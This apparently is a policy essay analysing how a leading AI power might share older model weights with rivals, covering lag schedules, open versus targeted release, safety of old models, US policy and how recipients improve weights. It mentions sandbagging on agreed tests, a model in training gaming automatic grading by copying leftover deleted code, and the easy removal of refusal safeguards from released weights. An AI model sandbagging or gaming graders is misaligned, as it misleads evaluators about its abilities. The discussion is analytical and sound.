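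The leader could also dispute what counts as deployment. For example, it is arguable whether Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview counted. Starting the lag at the end of training would not settle the dispute, because developers train in stages and save many versions along the way. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, interprets two of the unnamed models in METR's Anthropic data as earlier or later versions of models the public already had. The versions differ by 1.6 or 1.7 index points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. With differences this small, a leader could choose whichever version gave the lag a convenient start date.

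**One-generation lag.** Let $\tau$ be the number of months between releases. When the leader releases its third model, it shares its second, which is then $\tau$ months old. The second remains the follower's best model until the fourth release, when it is $2\tau$ months old. The follower then receives the third model, and the age drops back to $\tau$. With releases every four months, the age of the follower's best model rises from four months to eight in each cycle and averages six.

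If the leader's unreleased work keeps improving between releases, the ratio therefore swings between $2^{\tau/T}$ and $2^{2\tau/T}$. This range depends only on $\tau/T$, the release interval divided by the doubling time. If progress doubles in speed and the leader releases twice as often, the range doesn't change, whereas under a calendar lag the ratio would grow. If the leader keeps the same timetable and makes bigger jumps, the ratio grows much as it would under a calendar lag.

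The leader also decides when a generation ends. Under a calendar lag, postponing a release delays sharing only that model. If the lag is counted in generations, it also delays sharing the model already on sale, so a leader that does not want to share has a reason to hold back new products or to call each improvement an update to the old one. Product lines can also make it unclear which model is the previous generation. Anthropic's largest models belonged to its Opus family until the larger Mythos appeared, and dprkay found that METR's chart looks different depending on whether it follows the largest family or Opus alone. A leader could say that Opus preceded Mythos and share it, or that Mythos has no predecessor and share nothing.

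A technical definition of a generation would not solve this problem. An agreement could say that a new generation begins when pretraining loss falls by a set amount. But Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little by that measure. People who have used both would find it absurd to treat them as nearly equivalent.

**Gap cap.** This comes closest to what the follower wants, since it limits $G$, the difference in capability, and lets the lag vary. Suppose the leader promises to keep the follower within 8 index points, about the average gap Epoch found between open and closed models in early 2026. At 29 points a year the lag works out at 3.3 months. At half that pace, roughly Anthropic's before the speed-up, it is 6.6 months. (The calculation treats Anthropic's internal index and Epoch's as the same scale, which is only approximately right.)

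A cap on the capability gap is far more demanding for the leader than a fixed lag. The leader must let someone test its best unreleased model, and it must share its models sooner when they are improving fastest. Under the self-feeding growth described above, keeping the capability ratio under a cap eventually means sharing models only weeks old.

A cap on the capability gap can be gamed through the tests used to measure it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. If one side had held GPT-4o and the other o3, there would have been almost no gap in pretraining loss but a 22-point gap on the index.

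OpenAI has proposed loss as a shared measure for limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can oversee their models better. Those limits would apply to each company's own progress, not its progress relative to a rival's, but the measurement problem is the same. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, notes that a loss limit would give developers a reason to push harder on that stage. A cap on the gap between rivals would also require comparing their loss figures, which Mowshowitz says is hard because companies split text into fragments differently and test on different data.

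A leader could also train its model to do badly on the agreed tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project considers this danger under domestic regulation. It expects auditors to catch sandbagging by briefly training the model on the tested skill, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. It would also keep some of the benchmarks private.

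A sharing agreement also tempts the follower to understate its capabilities. The weaker its best model appears, the sooner the leader owes it a better one, so inspectors would have to test both sides' models and look for hidden ones in both countries.

### Limiting the gap between internal and public models

Each of these schedules lets the leader use a model in its own research before any lag or test applies to it. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2040 plan, has proposed limiting that use. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, but they could still sell newer models to the public. The project says this would probably create a "negative internal-public gap", in which customers get a model before the company's own researchers may work with it. At present, the company's researchers get models first.

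The rule is meant to slow down AI development inside the United States, not to reassure a rival. Its proponents argue that it delays the point at which AI could sabotage research or shape its own successor, and that it constrains development most if progress is running away. They add that people who doubt that AI will speed up research much could accept the rule with little sacrifice, since they expect it to change little.

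The simple growth model shows why the rule would have more effect in a fast world. Without it, the growth rate at any moment depends on the best model that exists at that moment. With it, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = c\,F(t-9)\,F(t),$$

so the rate during any nine months depends on models that already existed when the period began. Growth can still accelerate from one period to the next, but there is no longer a date $t^*$ at which it explodes. A follower with a lagged model would be much safer in that world, though its position could still worsen quickly.

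Lagged sharing leaves the follower's researchers less far behind when it is combined with the rule that the leader's researchers wait nine months after training ends to use a model. Suppose the leader deploys a model $D$ months after training ends and shares it $L$ months later. The follower's researchers get it $D + L$ months after training, so the rule reduces their delay relative to the leader's researchers from $D + L$ months to $D + L - 9$. With four months before deployment and a 12-month lag, the delay falls from 16 months to seven. With a five-month lag, the two teams would start using the model on the same day.

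That assumes the follower has no better model, but a follower not bound by the rule may well have one. If it matches American models four months after deployment, and American companies deploy four months after training, it has an equivalent model eight months after the leader finished training. The leader's researchers would still have a month to wait. A rule that bound only American companies would give a close follower better research tools, and no leader would accept that for long. The AI Futures Project treats domestic restraint as temporary for a similar reason. It guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, and it would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. As part of a sharing agreement, the rule would have to bind both sides.

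Enforcement is the other difficulty. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work inside a company counted as AI research. The proposal describes this as feasible after some trial and error. It favors exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies used them as cover. The nine months also run from the end of training, so there would again be disputes over when a model was finished, this time with the company wanting an early date. An American company might accept American auditors, but a rival government would want inspectors it trusted inside the laboratories, and the leading country would want the same in return.

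## Giving older models to selected governments or to everyone

A rival gets the leader's old model whether the leader publishes the weights or gives them to the rival privately. The choice of method determines who else gets the model and what the leader can ask for in return.

| | Open-weight release | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains on the leader | Everyone, roughly in proportion to their chips | The recipients |
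| Who can check the delivery | Anyone who downloads the model | The recipient |
| What terms the leader can set | A licence, which is hard to enforce against a state | Payment, inspections or changed conduct, backed by a threat to stop deliveries |
| How far the weights spread | Worldwide, within hours | To the recipients, until one of them leaks or sells the weights |
| What the leader can undo | Nothing already published | Nothing already delivered, though it can cut off one recipient and keep supplying the rest |

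### The case for publishing

A leader that publishes its older models needs no treaty, because it can simply announce a date and put the files online. It also never has to tell its voters that it gave a strategic asset to a named rival.

Publishing the weights also lets everyone check whether the leader kept its word. Customers who used the model while it was on sale still have their old test scores, so if the published weights did much worse, someone would probably notice within days. After a targeted transfer, only the recipient can make that comparison. If Beijing complained that Washington had sent a degraded copy and Washington denied it, other governments would struggle to tell who was right. Neither method would reveal a better model that the leader never deployed.

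Publishing a model makes it available to every country, but countries would benefit unequally because running a large model takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating the release of a model from people's ability to use it. It estimates that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in its original form cost at least $300,000, excluding servers. A ministry or a well-funded criminal group can afford that, but serving a whole economy takes vastly more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. If the benefit of a free model is proportional to the chips available to run it, China, the United States' main rival, would receive about 60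 percent of the benefit that goes abroad.

Smaller countries would also benefit, and the leader might gain influence over them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 national efforts to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 start wholly or partly from somebody else's open weights. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in August 2026 that closing down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push these builders towards Chinese models. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published that summer similarly argues that the world will judge American leadership by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem.

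This is a good argument for publishing competitive models, but it's weaker for publishing old ones. With stronger Chinese models already free, a year-old American model would have to attract developers by being more trusted.

Publishing older models also reduces the leader's sales, because those are the models it can offer cheaply. Some opponents of open weights call them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that free models discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. If the opponents are right, a leader that wants to calm a race might see the lower investment as a benefit.

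The largest weakness of publication is that the leader gets nothing enforceable in return. Licences can forbid certain uses, and Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's Llama licence rules out most military ones, but no court can make a rival's army comply. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned in a 2024 report that hostile states could build open models into their military planning and study them to learn how to train their own.

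A leader could keep publishing only while its rival publishes too. Chinese companies already publish most of the strongest open models, so the leader would at first be asking for something it already gets, but that may change. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through a developer's servers. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the top-ranked models as a target. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that exporters could still send restricted technologies abroad if they followed the rules, but that the draft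 would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. If the final rules stop Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, American negotiators would have something worth asking for. Threatening to stop publishing would still be a clumsy way to enforce the bargain, since a leader that stopped in order to punish one cheat would also cut off every other country.

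### The case for choosing recipients

Targeted transfer keeps weights away from criminals, terrorists and lone attackers. How much that matters depends on whom the leader fears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that his main worry was authoritarian governments with better AI than America's, and that misuse by others came second. On that ranking, it doesn't matter whether a model has open weights, and Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Someone who agrees with him would object to targeted transfer at least as strongly as to publication, because it strengthens the party he fears most. Someone who worries more about an engineered pandemic would see a rival government as the safer recipient, since it already has laboratories and weapons and would suffer from the pandemic too.

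Choosing recipients also gives the leader bargaining power, since it can withhold the next model from a follower that breaks the terms. But a follower that would trail by only six to eight months without help loses nothing if the leader withholds a year-old model. To have leverage, the leader has to share newer models, and a leak of those is more dangerous.

Leaks are the main practical objection. A recipient might lose the weights to hackers, pass them to an ally or sell them. Suppose that each recipient has a 5 percent chance per year of losing control of its copy, and that the risks are independent. (The 5 percent is invented.) With $n$ recipients holding the weights for $t$ years, the chance of at least one leak is

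$$1 - 0.95^{nt}.$$

If each recipient independently has a 5 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak within two years is about 10 percent with one recipient and 64 percent with ten. Sharing a model with many governments therefore amounts to an open-weight release on an unknown date, and each government the leader adds to reduce resentment brings that date closer.

Resale of model weights would probably be harder to stop than the smuggling of advanced chips to China, which Amodei describes as rampant. Smugglers have to carry chips across a border, while weights can be sent as a file. A leader could try to mark each recipient's copy so that a leaked version would reveal its source, but this could only assign blame afterwards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tracing where models come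 from among the field's unsolved problems. Recipient governments do have some reason to be careful, because a leak would also give the model to their own enemies and criminals. Secure chips that let a rival run a model without extracting it would deal with leaks more directly, if anyone can build them.

The governments left out are a separate problem. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized AI states, which they call "bridge powers", must choose between dependency and weakness. If these states adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can take their data, degrade the service or withdraw it. If they refuse, they fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues propose that the bridge powers pool chips, researchers and data to build a frontier model together.

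If Washington shared older models only with Beijing, that would considerably strengthen Abecassis and colleagues' argument that other states have reason to join the race. India or France would see the two strongest powers secure themselves against each other, with no guarantee for anyone else. Some of these states might then start racing, and Beijing, though reassured by the offer, could face new competitors. Publishing the models would weaken this motive, but Abecassis and colleagues don't think it would remove it. They expect security agencies to stop releases once open models become dangerous enough, and they argue that countries that only ever follow face rising costs as leaders take most of the economic gains.

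Governments that rely on a foreign company's models can lose access to them without warning. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A foreign government that held the weights could have kept using the models. This counts in favour of handing over weights of any age, whether to selected governments or to everyone, because a country can build on an old model that nobody can switch off.

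### Whether an old model is a safe one

A model's weights don't degrade with time, so an out-of-date model can still be dangerous to share. If it could help someone break into a hospital network when its developer deployed it, it has the same ability a year later, and it may be cheaper to run. Waiting makes sharing safer only through changes in the world around the model.

A leader sharing its models after 12 months would by now have shared Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. AISI tested that model in a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.5 got to around step 11 of 32, as did the open model GLM-5.2. So a year-old model can carry out roughly the first third of such an attack by itself. The simulation was easier than attacking a well-protected company because it had no active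 defenders or alarms, but a model could get further if a person helped it past the points where it stalled.

In the same tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model of similar skill on the shorter tests, cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to 2025, finds that in biology, models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. A leader sharing year-old models in December 2026 would be sharing these abilities. The tests measure knowledge and advice, and it remains uncertain how much either would help a novice build a working weapon.

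#### How long defences need

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in web servers. Its developer lets server companies use it first, and they fix the flaws it finds. When the developer releases the weights a year later, those servers no longer have the flaws. The model is then dangerous mainly to the many people who didn't install the fixes and the many owners of software that nobody checked.

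Biological defence is much slower than software defence. In Amodei's example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take several years in the best case, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. A year of warning helps little if nobody uses it to stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine factories. The industry letter argues that broad access to capable models helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants tests before release to settle the matter for each model. The answer probably differs between the two fields, with defenders better placed in software.

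Call the time that defences need the adaptation period, $A$. Publishing a model with a lag of $L$ months narrows the follower's gap only if $L$ is shorter than the unaided lag $U$, and it gives society enough time only if $L$ is at least as long as $A$. A leader that wants both therefore needs

$$A \le L < U.$$

$U$ is six to eight months and $A$ is several years for the worst biological threats, so no value of $L$ works for a model with dangerous biological skills. A narrow range of values may work for hacking skills, but nobody has measured how long the world's hospitals and water companies need to fix their systems.

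When $L$ is longer than $U$, publication adds little danger, because people can already download a model as strong. Publishing Opus 4.5 now would probably give hackers nothing that GLM-5.2 and its successors don't. This depends on rivals continuing to publish their best models. A release this old also does nothing for the follower, who can download the same rival models. Any release that reassures the follower would also give criminals something new.

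A shorter lag could release hacking skills well before open models have them. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that they made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had ever observed. A leader with an eight-month lag would have to publish GPT-5.5 in December 2026. Barry's October estimate put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking, which suggests that open models have nearly reached GPT-5.5's level or soon will. With a four-month lag, the leader would have had to publish GPT-5.5 in August, when open models were still well short of that level.

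The conflict gets worse as AI progress speeds up, because the lag has to shrink to keep the capability gap steady, but a shorter lag would not make hospitals install updates any faster. Better AI may well speed up defence by writing software fixes or designing vaccines, but manufacturing and clinical trials would still take time.

#### Safeguards don't travel with the weights

Developers protect the powerful models they sell by training them to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that screen questions and answers, and finding and closing suspicious accounts. Most of these protections run on the company's servers, so they aren't included in the model file. A model that was acceptably safe as a product can therefore be much more dangerous when its file is shared, even if the model is old.

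Casper and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes researchers at AISI, MIT and Hugging Face, explain why safeguards are weak once a model's weights are released. Whoever holds the weights can leave out the screening programs. Trained refusals stay in the weights, but further training can remove them, and the group reports that people have already altered and shared thousands of open text models for that purpose. Enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can at best make this harder. AISI's testers found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they could easily get round the refusals. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks, The Decoder reports.

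A developer also cannot correct its mistakes in copies of a model that others have downloaded. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would remain.

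Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, since a model cannot easily recall what it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, did not work. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can help with hacking, where attackers need much of the same knowledge as defenders and ordinary programmers.

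Filtering complicates lagged sharing because the developer has to filter the data before training. A leader that planned to publish its frontier model a year later would have to filter the model it sells today to drug companies, which may want the missing knowledge. It could instead train a second, filtered version to publish, but that version would be weaker than last year's frontier model, and the follower might reasonably feel cheated. A targeted transfer avoids this problem because the leader can give a rival government the unfiltered model.

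A leader might also reserve the right to hold back a model that proved too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommends a similar policy, in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and governments invest in society's preparedness. This is sensible for safety, but it undermines the reassurance that sharing gives the follower. If the leader runs the assessment, the follower can expect it to exaggerate the risks of the models that would help the follower most. A joint assessment, or one by a body that both sides trusted, would reduce this suspicion.

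The two methods can also work in sequence. A leader might give each model to the rival government after five months and publish it after two years. The short lag would limit the capability gap with the rival, and the longer one would allow time to build defences before the model became public. Excluded countries would know that they were at most two years behind. The plan relies on the rival keeping the weights secure for the 19 months in between, since any theft would end the adaptation period early.

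### American policy on staged and open release

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to influence who gets new American models and when. Early in June, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models came on 12 June.

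Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 initial partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one, as Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. A White House official later said that the government does not approve private releases, but CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access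 to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models.

Staged release, like lagged sharing, gives some people a model before others. Trusted users get it weeks ahead of the public. It shows that the US government is willing to choose who receives a private company's model, but not that it would choose a rival. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request, though no law required it to, which hints that an American company's promise might be fragile. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports complaints that American companies now faced a speed limit that their Chinese competitors did not.

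The dispute over open weights began soon afterwards, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched leading American models in several areas. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account in which senior officials considered sanctioning the Chinese makers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. In his July post, Amodei denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open weights. He asks instead for chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He adds that the testing would have to be global and include China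 to work.

The administration backed down for the time being. Its unpublished testing framework applies only to closed models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it explicitly excludes any restriction on open models after their release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering including open models. Tech Policy Press published an argument for roughly that position, saying that a ban would be a terrible idea but that open models should still have a duty to reduce risks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. The American response consisted of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American open models. The argument has since moved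 to Congress. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights.

An American company might find it easier to give an old model to the whole world than to one government. An export rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May had the same imbalance. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it controlled exports of the weights of certain closed models but exempted any model whose weights were public. In 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could even use two closed models, while the testing framework did not apply to open ones. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, was still asking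 in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A targeted transfer to China would therefore need at least the government's consent and probably its sponsorship. There is little sign that either government has discussed such a transfer. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention, even though AI safety was high on the agenda.

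## How an older model helps its recipient catch up

A follower that receives last year's model can keep training it, and each improvement makes its effective lag shorter than the agreed one. But the leader's researchers work with a newer model and usually with far more chips. The follower narrows the gap only if it improves the old model faster than the leader improves the new one.

### What the recipient can do with the weights

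A developer that receives finished weights avoids paying for pretraining and for the failed runs that come before a good one. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* counts this saving among the effects of publishing models, since companies no longer each pay for much the same training. A follower with few chips may also get a model it could not have trained itself, if the leader used more chips for pretraining than the follower owns.

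The recipient can then specialise the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, made a programming model from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, to improve the model's knowledge of programming. It then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each coding task several times in a copy of the software that Cursor's customers use, and training adjusted the weights to make the successful approaches more likely.

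Weights are also useful for making training data. A company that distils a model through its developer's servers pays for every request, may lose its account and usually sees only the finished text. With the weights, it can generate as much text as its chips allow. It can also read the exact probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and another model can learn more from those probabilities than from the text alone.

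Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a second model built from the same Kimi weights, gives the example of the model trying to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, which improves the model's probabilities, and then trains the model to produce the improved probabilities without the reminder.

AI agents can set and mark exercises as well. Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program that came with thorough tests. The model in training had to rebuild the feature, and Cursor used the original tests to mark the result. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Automatic marking can reward shortcuts. The model sometimes found traces of the deleted code and copied from them, in one case by working out the format of a leftover cache file. A follower that missed such shortcuts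 would overestimate how much its model had improved.

Weights also show how the developer designed the model, which the leading American companies keep secret. Cursor's researchers could say only that their Composer 2 is "likely smaller" than closed models of similar ability. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters (another name for its weights) but uses only 32 billion of them on each fragment of text, a design called a mixture of experts. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes a model faster to train and run, which suits Chinese developers with few chips. A follower that held an American model's weights could study such choices and copy the good ones. It would not learn what data the developer used or how the developer ran the training.

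The recipient can also use the model as a programmer and research assistant to help build its next system. The benefits of sharing could then compound, with each model speeding up work on its successor. But a 12-month-old model would not help researchers who already have a better one.

### The effective lag

Let $u$ be the factor by which the recipient improves the shared model. If the leader's capability doubles every $T$ months, the leader needs $T \log_2 u$ months to improve its own models by the same factor. The effective lag is therefore

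$$L_{\text{eff}} = L - T \log_2 u.$$

If the lag is 12 months, capability doubles every 5.5 months, and the follower improves the model by 50 percent ($u = 1.5$), the improvement is worth about 3.2 months and the effective lag falls to about 8.8 months. The follower would have to make the model about 4.5 times as capable to match the leader.

The formula assumes that the improvement takes no time. If it takes $d$ months, the leader moves on by $d$ months while the follower works, so

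$$L_{\text{eff}} = L + d - T \log_2 u.$$

Three months of work would wipe out nearly the whole gain from a 50 percent improvement:

| Improvement $u$ | Months of leader's progress it equals | Effective lag if instant | Effective lag if it takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

An improvement is worth making only if it exceeds $2^{d/T}$, which is about 1.46 for three months' work. A follower that managed only $u = 1.2$ in that time would do better to discard the result and use the leader's next delivery unmodified. The table also shows that a 12-month offer adds little today, because the follower's engineers would have to triple the old model's capability in three months just to match their country's current lag of six to eight months.

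The faster the leader progresses, the less the follower's work narrows the gap. If the leader's capability doubled every two months, a 50 percent improvement would equal only 1.2 months of the leader's progress, and the follower would lose even that gain if the work took longer than five weeks.

A more convenient measure is the follower's speed, $r$, which is the number of months of the leader's progress that the follower achieves in one month of work. Then $T \log_2 u = rd$, and the effective lag after $d$ months is

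$$L_{\text{eff}} = L + (1 - r)\,d.$$

The lag shrinks if $r$ is above 1 and grows if $r$ is below 1.

### What recipients have achieved

The oldest evidence comes from Chinese laboratories. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, many of these laboratories built their first language models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and on its architecture. Just over two years after that launch, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close enough to the best American models to shock investors. By September 2025 the borrowing had reversed, and 63 percent of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face started from a Chinese model.

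Llama probably gave Chinese developers a quicker start, but the order of events isn't enough to tell how much of their later progress came from it. They were also reading published research, buying American chips and training engineers. Some of them might have caught up just as fast by copying Llama's architecture and training their own weights.

Recent commercial use is easier to document, though most of it has little to do with catching up. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that American companies chose Chinese open models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to assist in about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts.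 The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company paid the Chinese developers.

A follower's economy could gain a great deal from an old American model in the same way, even if the follower's laboratories learned nothing from it. But such use creates dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe cheap exports of technology as a way to make foreign users dependent on it. Officials in Beijing who know that strategy would probably look for it in an American offer. They might avoid using American weights for anything important, or worry that their own laboratories would stop learning to pretrain large models and be stranded if deliveries ended.

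Cursor's two models are the best evidence for the size of $u$, because the company published scores for the base model and the improved one side by side. The scores below are Cursor's own measurements, except for Claude's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from that test's public leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
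| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 48.4 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 52.1 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 76.8 |

On CursorBench, Cursor's private test drawn from its engineers' real work, the base model was well behind Claude Opus 4.5. The improved model beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. The extra training was therefore worth more than two months of the leaders' progress, so $u$ was at least about 1.35. It was probably higher, because the base model started far below Opus 4.5. The closed models that Cursor tested gained about 4.5 points a month over this period. At that rate, a 25-point gain would take five or six months, which gives a $u$ of about 2. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January and Cursor released Composer 2 in March, so two months of work produced between two and six months of progress. That puts $r$ above 1 and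 perhaps near 3.

These are large gains, but they come from the test that most resembles Cursor's training. On Terminal-Bench, which sets a wider range of tasks on the command line, the gain was 14 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured a gain of 8.6 points, but Moonshot had reported a score of 73.0 for the same base model, which would make the gain less than a point. Cursor describes the two models' results on this test as similar. It published no scores for medicine, law or biology, so outsiders can't tell whether those skills stayed the same or got worse. A general improvement of 1.5 would be much harder to achieve than it looks from these figures.

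An improvement in one skill may be enough for a rival government. Its engineers could focus on hacking, as Cursor focused on programming, and close several months of the gap in hacking while remaining a year behind in everything else.

The gains from further training might also be limited. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, the follower could never get much more out of a shared model than the leader had put into it. Cursor checked this by tracking the model's average score and its best score over several attempts at a task. Both rose throughout training, which suggests that the model was gaining new abilities and not only becoming more consistent.

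Cursor's next attempt, Composer 2.5, supports this. It came out in May 2026 and started from the same January weights. It scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, about 6 points above Composer 2. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, gave it 63 on its index for programming agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. After two rounds of improvement, the old base was close to the newest closed models in programming but still behind them.

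#### What the improvement cost

Cursor needed a lot of computing power for these gains. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that after users discovered Composer 2 came from a Chinese model, a Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Cursor had therefore used about three times as much computing power on its own training as Moonshot had used on the base. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder reports that Cursor's share was 85 percent, nearly six times the base's share.

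Pretraining used to be by far the most expensive stage of building a model, so a free base model saved its recipient most of the cost. By Cursor's figures, it saved a quarter of the cost in March and 15 percent in May. If developers keep spending more on the later stages, an old model's weights will save the recipient a shrinking share of the cost.

Cursor has since moved on from borrowed weights and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total computing power. Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August and that Cursor told the congressional investigators in November that it was considering giving up Chinese models. The Chinese laboratories that began with Llama also moved to their own models. So old weights seem to help most when a developer has enough chips to improve a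 model but too few to pretrain a better one. China's leading laboratories have already passed that stage, although further limits on their chip supply could push them back into it.

### The leader's faster research

Cursor was competing with closed models in one skill. A government that wanted to keep up in every skill would have to match the leader's whole research effort, in which AI systems do more and more of the work.

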